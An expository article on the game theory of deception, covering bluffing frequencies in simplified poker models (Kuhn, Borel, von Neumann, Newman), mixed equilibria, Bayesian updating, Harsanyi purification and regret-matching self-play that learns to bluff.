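# Bluffing, Lying and Betrayal in Game Theory: Why Deception Can Be an Equilibrium Strategy

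## Hidden information, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. It covers parlour games such as poker, as well as auctions, price wars and arms negotiations. One of its best-known results is that in many games where one player knows something the others do not, a player who sometimes misleads the others earns more than one who never does, even when the others expect it. The standard example is the bluff in poker, a bet that the player expects to lose if anyone calls. Similar reasoning applies to a general's feint or a false promise to an ally.

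John von Neumann, the mathematician who proved the founding theorem of game theory in 1928, reportedly thought that deception set real games apart from calculation. Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes* reprints Jacob Bronowski's recollection, presumably not word for word, of a wartime conversation with him. Von Neumann called chess a form of computation because in theory every position has a right answer, even if nobody can work it out. "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception," he went on. He had a point about chess, at least. Both players see the whole position, so a perfect plan would work just as well if the opponent knew it, whereas a poker player whose opponent could see his cards would soon lose his money.

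### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game has players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, in money, points or anything else the player cares about.

A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could come up, so a poker strategy includes an action for every hand the player might hold. This matters for deception because someone can know an opponent's strategy and still not know the opponent's cards. If the plan is to bet always with an ace and one time in three with a queen, a rival who knows the plan still cannot tell which card is behind a particular bet.

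A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the others' strategies. In a zero-sum game, such as poker among friends, the players' gains and losses cancel out. Two players in a zero-sum game have no interests in common, so neither has any reason to help the other learn the truth. With three or more players, two can gain together at the expense of a third, which makes alliances and betrayal possible.

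### Hidden facts and hidden intentions

Hidden information is anything relevant to the game that one player knows and another does not. In poker, it consists of facts about the face-down cards, which are fixed once they are dealt. In the board game Diplomacy, it consists of the players' intentions. Seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century, bargain in private, and then reveal their written orders all at once. Every army and fleet is visible on the map, but each player conceals the orders they intend to write.

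A poker player who bluffs misleads her opponent about a fact, the cards she holds. The opponent can start from the odds of each card, which follow from the composition of the deck. Intentions come with no such odds, so a Diplomacy player who wonders whether her neighbour will attack can only consider what the neighbour stands to gain. A statement of intention can also be sincere when the speaker makes it and false an hour later, because the speaker can change his mind. Players therefore deceive each other about facts with bluffs and false reports, and about intentions with feints and broken promises. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of how people draw inferences from each other's actions, makes the same distinction. Most of it covers players who hold private information, and a short separate part covers messages about intentions, which can matter even when every player knows all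 the facts of the game.

### Matching pennies: why a predictable player loses

The simplest game of hidden intentions is matching pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails in secret and then show their coins at the same time. Alice wins Bob's penny if the coins match, and Bob wins hers if they differ. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob's is the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
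|---|---|---|
| Alice shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Alice shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Suppose Bob shows heads 60% of the time. Once Alice notices, she shows heads every round, wins 60 rounds in a hundred, loses 40, and comes out 20 pennies ahead. Now let q be the probability that Bob shows heads. Alice earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average by showing heads, and 1 − 2q by showing tails. Unless q is exactly one half, one of these numbers is positive, and Alice can profit by choosing that side. At q = 1/2 both are zero, so neither side gives her a profit. The equation 2q − 1 = 1 − 2q is called an indifference condition because it sets a player's average earnings from two actions equal. Solving it gives the probabilities that the *opponent* must use. The same calculation with Bob's earnings shows that Alice must also show heads half of the time.

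Bob has to choose at random as well as show heads and tails equally often. If he strictly alternates between them, he shows each half of the time, but he loses every round once Alice spots the pattern. People are rather bad at choosing randomly, and in laboratory versions of the game they tend to switch sides too often.

A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, while a pure strategy involves no chance. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever the two players choose, the loser would have done better by turning the coin over. Its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with both players choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every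 game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium once mixing is allowed. He also showed that an equilibrium mixture can include only actions that are each a best response to the other players' strategies, so all the actions in the mixture must have the same expected payoff.

If Bob plays heads and tails with equal probability, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so she gains nothing by randomising. She could show heads every time. In equilibrium she still plays 50/50, because Bob would have a profitable reply to anything else. This protects her from losing on average, but it also keeps her from winning, even if Bob foolishly shows heads every time. *Testing randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) observes that it is easy not to lose at the game and much harder not to miss a chance of winning. To take Bob's money, Alice has to detect his habit and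 show heads more often herself, which makes her predictable too.

### The value of a game

Matching pennies is symmetrical, so neither side comes out ahead. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) gives an asymmetrical example called Pick-a-Hand. One player, Hider, puts either one gold coin in his left hand or two in his right. The other, Chooser, then picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it.

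If Hider uses his left hand with probability y, Chooser earns y coins on average by picking left and 2(1 − y) by picking right. Hider wants to minimize the larger of these amounts, so he makes them equal by setting y = 2/3. Chooser then expects two thirds of a coin whichever hand she picks. By the same reasoning, Chooser can guarantee herself an average of at least two thirds of a coin by picking left with probability 2/3. Hider therefore risks the bigger prize less often than the smaller one, but he must risk it sometimes, or Chooser would pick left every time.

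The figure on which the two calculations agree, here 2/3, is the value of the game. Chooser should be willing to pay any price below it for a turn. Von Neumann's theorem of 1928, the minimax theorem, establishes that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when she uses the mixed strategy x and her opponent uses y. Then

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = V.

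The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which her opponent can hold her. Karlin and Peres stress that a player can secure the value even if her opponent knows her strategy, that is, the probabilities with which she chooses each action. She must hide only the action she has randomly selected for this round.

### What an action gives away

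When a player holds a hidden fact, any action she takes may reveal some of it. Karlin and Peres use a simple game to show how this can hurt her. A fair coin toss selects one of two payoff tables, and only the first player learns the result. Her opponent sees her choose "up" or "down" before he chooses "left" or "right". The first player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Heads, left | Heads, right | Tails, left | Tails, right |
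|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Down | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

After heads, "up" beats "down" whatever the opponent does, and after tails "down" beats "up". If she plays the better row each time, the opponent can infer the coin toss from her move. He answers "up" with "right", which gives her 1, and "down" with "left", which gives her 2, for an average of 1.5. If she ignores the coin and always plays "down", he learns nothing, and she averages 2.5. Karlin and Peres compare this to the Allies' situation in the Second World War after Polish and British cryptanalysts had broken the German Enigma code. Each use of a decoded message risked showing the Germans that their code was no longer safe.

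Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate exactly how much an action reveals. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, describes a two-player poker game played with an ace, a king and a queen. Each player gets one card. The first player may bet or fold, and if he bets, the second may call or fold. Suppose the second player holds the king. Before the first player acts, he is equally likely to have the ace or the queen. Suppose also that he always bets with the ace and bets with the queen one time in three. If he bets, the probability that he has the ace rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

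Counting cases gives the answer quickest. In twelve such deals he holds the ace six times and bets all six. He holds the queen six times and bets twice. That makes eight bets, six of them with the ace, so the probability of an ace has gone from 1/2 to 6/8, or 3/4. In symbols,

P(ace | bet) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

The result is her posterior belief, the probability she assigns to a fact after seeing an action. It depends on his strategy as much as on his action. If he never bet with the queen, the same bet would make her certain he held the ace, and if he always did, her belief would stay at 1/2. Because he bets with one queen in three, his bet makes the ace more likely but not certain.

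### Equilibrium with beliefs

Nash's definition needs some tightening for games like this, where players move in turn and draw conclusions as they go. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* illustrates the problem with a gift game. The first player is either a friend or an enemy of the second, knows which, and may offer her a gift. In one version, she would rather accept a gift, even from an enemy, than refuse it. Yet there is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody offers her a gift because she plans to refuse. Refusing would be a mistake if a gift came, but none does, so the plan never lowers her payoff and she has no reason to change it.

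A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out. It consists of a strategy for each player and that player's beliefs about what the others are hiding, at every point where the player might have to act. Each strategy must be a best response at every such point, given those beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

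In another version of the gift game, a gift is worth 1 to the second player if it comes from a friend and −1 if it comes from an enemy, and refusing gives her 0. If she thinks the giver is a friend with probability q, accepting is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so she should accept when q is above one half. But q depends on who makes offers. If friends and enemies both always do, she learns nothing from an offer, and q is the share of friends among the people she might meet. If only enemies do, q is zero. Her best reply therefore depends on the giver's strategy, and his depends on hers. In an equilibrium, each strategy is a best reply to the other. Bayes' rule can't determine her belief after an action that nobody was supposed to take, because the formula gives 0/0. The definition of equilibrium then permits any belief, so some games have several equilibria, a few of which rest on rather strange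 beliefs.

Sobel calls an equilibrium separating when a player's action reveals the hidden fact completely, and pooling when players act the same whatever they know, so that the action reveals nothing. Bluffing with one queen in three falls between the two. It fits the definition of equilibrium for the player with the king, because she does equally well by calling or folding. If she calls, she loses 2 chips three times in four and wins 2 the fourth time, an average loss of 1 chip, and if she folds, she also loses 1 chip.

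The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* informally defines Nash equilibrium as a situation in which every player acts optimally given his or her beliefs about the others' choices, and those beliefs are correct. The player with the king therefore also knows that a quarter of the bets she faces are bluffs. In the equilibrium of the simplified three-player poker game that Nash solved in his 1951 paper, the last player bets on a low card about 64% of the time when the other two have passed, and the other two know this. If opponents know how often a player misleads them, how can the player benefit from misleading them?

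## Why a poker player must bluff, how often and with which hands

A bluff can make money even against an opponent who knows exactly how often to expect one, because she cannot tell which bets are bluffs. If she calls every bet, she pays off the strong hands, and if she always folds, she gives up the pot to the weak ones. A game with one hidden card and one bet is enough to show this mathematically, though Kuhn noted in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* that people generally thought of bluffing as psychology and so supposed that mathematics could not deal with it.

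### One hidden card, one bet

Two players each put 1 chip into the pot. One of them, the bettor, draws a card that only he sees, which is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. He can check, in which case the better hand takes the 2 chips, or he can bet 2 more. After a bet, the other player can fold and let him have the pot, or call by matching his 2 chips, and then the better hand takes all 6. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this game for any ante, any bet and any chance of a winning card. The game resembles the last round of betting in real poker when two players are left and one has either completed a strong hand or missed it.

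The bettor should always bet with a winning card, since a check earns him 2 chips and a bet earns at least that. We still need to find how often he should bet with a losing card and how often his opponent should call. The calculation is simpler if we treat the antes as belonging to neither player, so that a player who gives up the pot earns 0 from that point on.

Take the caller first. Let β be the share of his bets that are bluffs. If she calls a bluff, she gains the 2 chips in the pot and the 2 he has just bet. If she calls a winning card, she loses 2. On average a call earns her

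4β − 2(1 − β) = 6β − 2,

and a fold earns 0. The two are equal when β = 1/3. If he bluffs less than that, she should fold every time, and if he bluffs more, she should call every time. He always bets his winning cards, which make up half of his hands, so to have one bluff for every two bets with a winner he must bluff with half of his losing cards.

Now let c be the probability that she calls. A bluff wins 2 chips if she folds and loses 2 if she calls, for an average of

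2(1 − c) − 2c = 2 − 4c.

Checking a losing card earns 0, so he is indifferent between bluffing and checking when c = 1/2. So in equilibrium he bluffs with half of his losing cards, and she calls half of his bets. As in matching pennies, each player's frequency is the one that makes the other player indifferent.

A winning card earns the bettor 4 chips when his opponent calls and 2 when she folds, or 3 on average. A losing card earns him nothing on average, whatever he does with it. Over both kinds of card, he takes 1.5 chips per hand, a profit of half a chip on his ante. The next table gives his average take when each player sticks to one plan.

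| | She always folds to a bet | She always calls a bet |
|---|---|---|
| He never bluffs | 1 | 2 |
| He bluffs with every losing card | 2 | 1 |

Apart from the size of the stakes, this is matching pennies again, since every entry is half a chip above or below 1.5. If he never bluffs, his bets reveal his cards, so she learns to fold and he takes 1 chip. He would take the same amount playing with his cards face up, because she would fold to every winner and he would check every loser. If he always bluffs, she learns to call, and he again takes 1 chip.

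The extra half chip comes from the winning cards, since the bluffs lose 2 chips as often as they win 2. If he never bluffs, she never calls, and each winning card earns 2 chips. If he bluffs at the right rate, she calls half the time, and each winning card earns 3 on average. Bernasconi, Lorenz and Spöhel, in *Von Neumann and Newman poker with a flip of hand values*, describe bluffing as a "game-theoretic necessity" because it induces the opponent to call with mediocre hands, so the good hands earn more.

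Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* of 1944. In the words that Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, quote from the book, a player may want to give "a (false) impression of strength in (real) weakness", or the reverse, an impression of weakness when he is strong. The first motive is the familiar one of stealing the pot with a bad hand. It pays against people who fold too often, but against a caller in equilibrium it earns nothing in this game. The second motive is worth a chip on every winning card. He can satisfy it without ever acting weak, because his known habit of bluffing makes each strong bet look a little doubtful. (Whether he deceives an opponent who knows his habit depends on the definition of deception.)

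### How often to bluff and to call

For a pot of P and a bet of B, the caller stands to gain P + B from calling a bluff and to lose B from calling a winner. The bettor gains P from a bluff that works and loses B from one that fails. The same two equations become

β(P + B) = (1 − β)B, so β = B/(P + 2B),

(1 − c)P = cB, so c = P/(P + B).

The table applies them to three bets into a pot of 2. The last column is the bettor's average take when he is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand.

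| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets she calls | Bettor's average take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half the pot) | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 2 (the pot) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 4 (twice the pot) | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1.67 |

The larger the bet, the more often it should be a bluff. The caller risks more to win the same pot, so she needs to catch a bluff more often to break even. As the bet grows without limit, the share of bets that are bluffs approaches one half and the bettor's take approaches the whole pot. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished 1976 result by the poker theorist Cutler that the bettor in this game should always bet the maximum. If he bets less, or bets different amounts with winners and losers, the caller can exploit this without risk.

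The share β refers to all of his bets. To find how often he should bluff when he actually holds a losing card, let w be his chance of a winning one. The answer is

(w/(1 − w)) × B/(P + B).

*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (Friedman, 1971) gives the example of a player who appears to have the best hand a quarter of the time and can bet the size of the pot. He should bluff with 1/6 of his losing hands, which is the ratio of his winning hands to his losing hands (1/3) multiplied by the bet's share of the pot after he bets (1/2). The same rule explains why the player in the ace-king-queen game bet with one queen in three. He bet 1 chip into a pot of 2, and against a king he was equally likely to hold the ace or the queen, so the formula gives 1 × 1/3.

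Her calling frequency doesn't depend on w unless w is so large that, even if he bluffs with every losing card, he bluffs too rarely to make a call worthwhile. For a bet the size of the pot, this happens when he has the winning card at least two times in three. He should then bet every hand, and she should fold every time.

Ferguson and Ferguson take a realistic case from five-card stud, a form of poker in which each player has one card face down and the rest face up. The bettor shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and his opponent shows a pair of kings. He wins only if his hidden card is a 4 or a 9, which would complete a straight. She can see 9 of the 52 cards, so if she does not hold a 4 or a 9 herself, 8 of the other 43 would give him the winning hand and 35 would not. If he bets the size of the pot, he should bluff with one losing card for every two winning cards, or four of the 35. He could, for example,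 choose the four jacks. His hidden card is dealt at random, so he doesn't need to toss a coin to decide when to bluff.

This calculation ignores the earlier rounds of betting, which will have made some hidden cards more likely than others. Ferguson and Ferguson think it would be remarkable if both players arrived at the same estimate of w, as the model requires. She also knows her own hidden card, and he doesn't. A player may also unknowingly give his hand away by hesitating or fidgeting. The formulas are therefore a more reliable guide to proportions than to how to play a particular hand.

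With two rounds of betting, a good player starts more bluffs than he finishes. Suppose the first bet is 2 chips and the second is 6, each equal to the pot, and the bettor has a winning card no more than four times in nine. In Ferguson and Ferguson's solution, the caller again calls half of the bets in each round, but five out of nine first-round bets are now bluffs. If she calls, the bettor gives up three out of five of those bluffs and bets again with the other two. That leaves two bluffs for every four winning cards, so one in three second-round bets is a bluff, as usual. He can bluff so often in the first round because a call no longer ends the betting. The caller may still face a second, larger bet, and a winning card now earns him 4.5 chips on average instead of 3.

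### Hands of every strength

A model in which every card is certain to win or certain to lose leaves out the middling hands that make up most of poker. Émile Borel, the French mathematician, and von Neumann both included them by giving each player a random number between 0 and 1, where every value is equally likely and a higher number is a better hand. Ferguson and Ferguson compare the two versions in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. In both, each player antes 1 chip and sees only their own number. The first player may bet a fixed amount B, and the second may call or fold in response. The models differ only in what happens when the first player doesn't bet.

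In Borel's 1938 model, *la relance*, the first player must bet or fold. Suppose B = 2 and the second player calls with hands above c. Compared with folding, betting a hand below c gains the first player 2 chips if she folds and loses him 2 if she calls, so he is indifferent when 2c − 2(1 − c) = 0, or c = 1/2. He then bets all of his hands above 1/2 and half of those below, so one bet in three is again a bluff. Because he must bet or fold, he loses an average of 1/4 chip per hand.

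In von Neumann's model, published in 1944, the first player can check, and the players then compare hands for the 2 chips in the pot. The first player's best strategy is to bet with hands below some number a or above some larger number b, and to check in between. His bets with hands below a are bluffs. His bets with hands above b are value bets, which he hopes the second player will call with worse hands. She calls with hands above a number c between a and b. Three indifference conditions determine a, b and c, here with B = 2.

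- At c, she is indifferent between calling and folding. Her hand beats only the bluffs, so a call wins 4 chips against hands below a and loses 2 against hands above b: 4a = 2(1 − b).
- At a, he is indifferent between checking and bluffing. A check wins the pot when her hand is below a, and a bluff wins it when her hand is below c but otherwise loses 2: 2a = 2c − 2(1 − c).
- At b, he is indifferent between checking and betting for value. The bet makes a difference only if she calls, and it breaks even if he beats exactly half of her calling hands. So b lies midway between c and 1: 2b − c = 1.

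The solution is a = 1/9, c = 5/9 and b = 7/9. The bettor bluffs with the worst ninth of his hands and bets for value with the best two ninths, so again one bet in three is a bluff. The value of the game to him is 1/9 of a chip per hand.

She now calls with 4/9 of her hands rather than half, because a weak hand that he checks is no longer worthless: it sometimes beats a weaker one. To leave him indifferent between bluffing and checking at a = 1/9, she has to let bluffs make a small profit. When she calls this often, a bluff earns 2/9 chip on average, the same as he would earn by checking a hand of 1/9.

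Most of his advantage still comes from the good hands. Compared with checking every hand, which would break even, his value bets earn 8/81 chip per hand and his bluffs 1/81. But the value bets are profitable only because he also bluffs. If he stops bluffing and keeps betting his best two ninths, she can fold every hand below 23/27, and he does slightly worse than if he had never bet. As long as he refuses to bluff and she responds correctly, no other threshold for his value bets does better than checking every hand.

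The result also holds exactly with a small pack of cards. Each player draws from a separate pack numbered 1 to 9, and they split the pot if they tie. She calls with a 6 or higher. The table gives the bettor's average earnings from each card, in ninths of a chip, again treating the antes as belonging to neither player.

| His card | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
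| Check | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Bet 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |

He should bet with the 1, the 8 and the 9 and check everything else. If he does, her calling rule is a best response too. With any card from 2 to 7, she beats one of his three betting cards and loses to the other two. Calling therefore gains her 4 chips one time in three and loses her 2 chips the other two times, so she breaks even on average. The value of this game is also 1/9. Each player's card determines what to do, so neither player randomises.

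### Why the worst hands make the best bluffs

The bottom row of the table is flat from 1 to 5 because she calls only with better cards, so a bluff with any of these wins when she folds and loses when she calls. The top row rises steadily because a better card wins more often when he checks. Bluffing with a 5 therefore gives up a card that could have won about half the time by checking, while bluffing with a 1 gives up almost nothing. Ferguson and Ferguson remark that professional gamblers know this rule from experience.

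That reason doesn't apply in Borel's model, where a player who doesn't bet forfeits the pot whatever he holds. He can bluff with any half of his hands below 1/2 without changing the value of the game. Ferguson and Ferguson nevertheless recommend the better half, from 1/4 to 1/2, because it wins more when the second player calls carelessly. If she calls with a hand of 0.3, for example, a bluff with 0.45 beats her but a bluff with 0.1 doesn't. Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy admissible if every strategy that does better against one opposing strategy does worse against another. Betting everything above 1/4 is the only optimal strategy in Borel's model that is admissible.

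Both rules can apply in a single hand. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy, in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, extend von Neumann's game by letting the second player raise, which means matching a bet and adding another. When bets and raises are the size of the pot, the first player bluffs with the worst 2/21 of his hands. The second player raises as a bluff with hands between 23/42 and 24/42, the best of the hands she would otherwise fold. A third of his bets and a third of her raises are bluffs. The first player could check and perhaps win, so he bluffs with hands that have little chance of winning that way. The second player would get nothing by folding, as in Borel's game, so she bluffs with hands that might still win if he calls her raise with something weak.

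Giving the second player more options can also reverse the advantage. If she may bet after the first player checks, but neither may raise, he loses an average of 1/12 of a chip per hand when bets equal the pot. He bluffs with hands below 1/12, and she bluffs with hands below 1/6 after he checks. Bluffs still make up one third of each player's bets.

### How much to bet

In von Neumann's model the value of the game to the first player for a fixed bet B is

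V(B) = B/((B + 1)(B + 4)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4 − B² = 0, so the best bet is 2 chips, the size of the pot. Bets of 1 and 4 each reduce his average profit from 1/9 to 1/10. In the game with a single hidden card, a bigger bet was always better because his winning card could not lose. Here even a hand of 0.9 sometimes meets a better one. A small bet wins little from the weaker hands that call it, but as he bets more, his opponent calls with stronger hands, until most of the hands that call beat his.

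The players fix the size of this bet before they see their hands. Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing*, studied a game in which the first player chooses between two bet sizes after seeing his hand. Their game extends Borel's, so the first player must fold if he doesn't bet. For bets of 1 and 2, the formulas that Ferguson and Ferguson reproduce give the following plan.

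| Hand | Action |
|---|---|
| below 1/12 | fold |
| 1/12 to 1/6 | bet 2 as a bluff |
| 1/6 to 1/3 | bet 1 as a bluff |
| 1/3 to 5/6 | bet 1 |
| above 5/6 | bet 2 |

A quarter of the small bets and a third of the large ones are bluffs, as the formula B/(P + 2B) requires. If he made large bets only with strong hands, she would stop calling them, so he has to bluff with bets of both sizes. Setting the smaller bet to zero turns the game into von Neumann's, because betting zero is the same as checking.

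In 1959 D. J. Newman solved the version in which the first player may bet any amount. The first player's advantage rises from 1/9 to 1/7 of a chip per hand. He checks with hands between 1/7 and 4/7, and with any other hand he bets an amount that depends on the hand. Ferguson and colleagues give formulas for the bet sizes.

| Bet | He holds either | or | She calls above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.810 | 0.429 |
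| 2 | 0.071 | 0.893 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.952 | 0.714 |

A bet of 4 chips narrows the bettor's hand to two possible values, 0.037 and 0.952. His opponent can't tell which he holds, and the odds between the two make her indifferent between calling and folding. This works only because she can't raise, and Ferguson and colleagues warn that it would be a poor strategy against someone who can.

*Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy* (Norman, 2012) disputes part of Newman's solution. Norman first shows that von Neumann's equilibrium breaks down when the first player can choose between even two bet sizes. He then argues that Newman's pairing of one weak hand with one strong hand for each bet fails if the game has a large but finite number of possible hands. The two hands in a pair would then be equally likely, which makes the caller indifferent at the required threshold for only one bet size. In Norman's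 version, the first player chooses a bet at random with every hand below 1/7, and larger bets are more likely. This fits the common intuition that a poker player makes a huge bluff with the worst possible hand only some of the time. Norman disputes how Newman spreads the bluffs across bet sizes, but he keeps the first player's checking range and the caller's thresholds, and agrees that every hand below 1/7 earns the same from any bet.

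In many forms of poker, players bet before they know how good their final hands will be. Bernasconi and colleagues add this to von Neumann's model by letting the lower hand win with a fixed probability q. At first, this uncertainty helps the bettor. With pot-sized bets, his share of the pot rises from 5/9 at q = 0 to 7/12 at q = 1/3. He needs fewer bluffs as q rises, because the chance that a lower hand will win gives his opponent another reason to call. From q = 1/3 onwards, she calls every bet, and he stops bluffing and bets the better half of his hands. So a player must bluff because his opponent would otherwise fold, and he can stop if she has enough reason to call anyway.

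### Does an indifferent player have any reason to get the frequency right?

In the game with a single hidden card, as in matching pennies, a player gains nothing by randomising when the other plays the equilibrium strategy, so neither seems to have a reason to choose the correct frequency.

As in matching pennies, a player who departs from equilibrium can be exploited, and here the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose the bettor bluffs with a share s of his losing cards. He takes 1 + s chips on average if his opponent always folds and 2 − s if she always calls. At s = 1/2, he averages 1.5 whatever she does. If he bluffs with only a quarter of his losing cards and she notices, she folds every time and he takes 1.25. If he bluffs with three quarters, she calls every time and he again takes 1.25. She can be exploited too. If she calls only 30% of the time, he can bluff with every losing card and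 take 1.7.

The risk of being exploited is a good reason for a player to stay close to the equilibrium against an observant opponent. But if she calls half the time whatever he does, every bluffing frequency earns him the same 1.5 chips, so a mistake loses him chips only if she notices it and changes her play. In a single hand against a stranger, fear of exploitation can't explain why he would keep his bluffing frequency at one half.

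Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, closed the gap in a different way. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons. A player may feel daring one evening and tired and cautious the next. He knows his own mood and has a definite best action, so he never has to randomise. His opponent doesn't know his mood, so his behaviour looks random to her. Harsanyi proved that as these variations shrink, the frequencies of the actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium. The result is known as the purification theorem because it explains a mixed strategy as the combined effect of many pure ones.

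The theorem is easy to check in the betting game. Suppose the bettor gets a thrill from bluffing and the other player gets a similar satisfaction from calling, each worth between 0 and 0.1 chip. The amounts vary independently from hand to hand, every value in the range is equally likely, and each player knows only his or her own. In equilibrium, he bluffs with a losing card whenever the thrill is worth more than about 0.052 chip, which happens 48.2% of the time. She calls whenever her satisfaction is worth more than about 0.049 chip, which happens 51.3% of the time. If the range is ten times smaller, the frequencies become 49.8% and 50.1%. Neither player chooses at random, and neither is indifferent except exactly at the thresholds. The frequencies stay close to one half because if he bluffed noticeably more often, she would want to call almost whatever her satisfaction, and he would then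 want to stop bluffing.

In von Neumann's game, the first player's cards determine whether he bluffs, as moods do in Harsanyi's argument. He strictly prefers to bluff with a hand of 0.05 and to check with one of 0.15. The second player is still indifferent between calling and folding with any hand between 1/9 and 7/9. But Ferguson and Ferguson show that only one of her optimal strategies is admissible, which is to call with every hand above 5/9 and fold the rest. Calling with her better hands makes her more likely to win if he mistakenly bluffs with a middling hand.

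Harsanyi's theorem requires the private variations to be independent between players, and it fails in some unusual games. Poker also has several stages, so a player may have to interpret an action that never occurs in equilibrium, and Bayes' rule does not determine what the player should then believe. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, address this problem by attaching a small private variation to every possible ending of the game.

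Purification also assumes that the players already have correct beliefs about each other's frequencies, and leaves open how they acquire them. Guazzini and Vilone simulated four players learning a stripped-down poker game by simple trial and error. The players started out folding, calling and raising at random. After each hand, they made an action more likely if it had won chips and less likely if it had lost them. Over games of 2,000 hands, they came to raise more often with good hands than with bad ones. They also raised with some middling hands more often than the size of the pot seemed to justify, which Guazzini and Vilone interpret as bluffing. The evidence is rather weak, since a crude learning rule that never quite settled down could also produce an irregular pattern of raises.

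## How programs learn to bluff by playing against themselves

Guazzini and Vilone's simulated players learned by a crude rule that does not guarantee a good strategy. Regret matching is almost as simple, but it leads to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A program that uses it plays against a copy of itself, a method known as self-play, and after each round calculates what each of its actions would have earned. This is enough for the program to learn to bluff without being explicitly programmed to do so.

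### Regret matching

Suppose that in round t a player would have earned v_t(a) by choosing action a, and that he actually chose among his actions with probabilities π_t. His regret for action a after T rounds is

R_T(a) = sum over t = 1, …, T of [v_t(a) − sum over b of π_t(b) v_t(b)].

The second term in the brackets is what he earned on average with his actual strategy, so the regret is how much more he would have earned by choosing a every time. In the next round he ignores the actions with negative regret and chooses the others in proportion to their regrets:

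π_{T+1}(a) = max(R_T(a), 0) / sum over b of max(R_T(b), 0).

If no action has positive regret, he chooses all of them equally often.

We can try this on the game with one hidden card, a pot of 2 chips and a bet of 2. The bettor always bets his winning cards, so he only has to learn how often to bluff with a losing one. If his opponent calls with probability c, bluffing with every losing card earns him 1 − 2c chips per hand more than checking them. If he bluffs with a share s of his losing cards, calling every bet earns his opponent 2s − 1 chips per hand more than folding. He starts by never bluffing, and she starts by calling a quarter of his bets.

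In the first round, bluffing would have earned him half a chip, but he earned nothing, so his regret for bluffing is 1/2. Always calling would have cost her 1 chip and her actual strategy cost her 1/4, so her regret is −3/4 for calling and 1/4 for folding. In the second round, he bluffs with every losing card and she folds every time. Calling would have earned her 1 chip, which raises her regret for calling to 1/4, the same as for folding. In the third round, she calls half of his bets. Calling all of them would have earned her half a chip more, so from then on she calls every time.

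| Round | He bluffs | She calls | Regret: bluff | Regret: check | Regret: call | Regret: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | −3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | −5/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | −9/4 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/6 | 4/3 | 3/4 | −23/12 |

By the sixth round his bluffs have lost so many chips that he makes only a third of them, and in the seventh he stops bluffing altogether. Nothing in the calculation refers to what his opponent believes. He starts bluffing because bluffs would have made money and stops because they have been losing it. (Whether such a program deceives anyone depends on whether deception requires an intention.)

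### Why the average approaches equilibrium

The strategies in the table keep cycling. Once he stops bluffing, she learns to fold, and then he learns to bluff again. Their averages over all rounds slowly approach the equilibrium, in which he bluffs with half of his losing cards and she calls half of his bets. After 20 rounds he has bluffed with 48% of his losing cards and she has called 35% of his bets. After 40 rounds the figures are 47% and 60%.

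To see why this works, let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies and u(x, y) the first player's payoff. Let R₁ and R₂ be each player's largest regret after T rounds. R₁ is what the first player would have earned with his best fixed action, minus what he did earn. R₂ is the same for his opponent, whose earnings are his with the sign reversed. When we add the two, the actual earnings cancel out, which leaves

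max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

The left side is the gap between the most he could earn against her average strategy and the least she could hold him to if he played his own. The value of the game lies between these two amounts, so if the gap is small, each average strategy guarantees almost as much as an equilibrium strategy does. In the example, the largest regrets after 40 rounds are 2.60 and 2.51, so the gap is 5.11/40, or 0.13 chip, down from 0.35 after six rounds.

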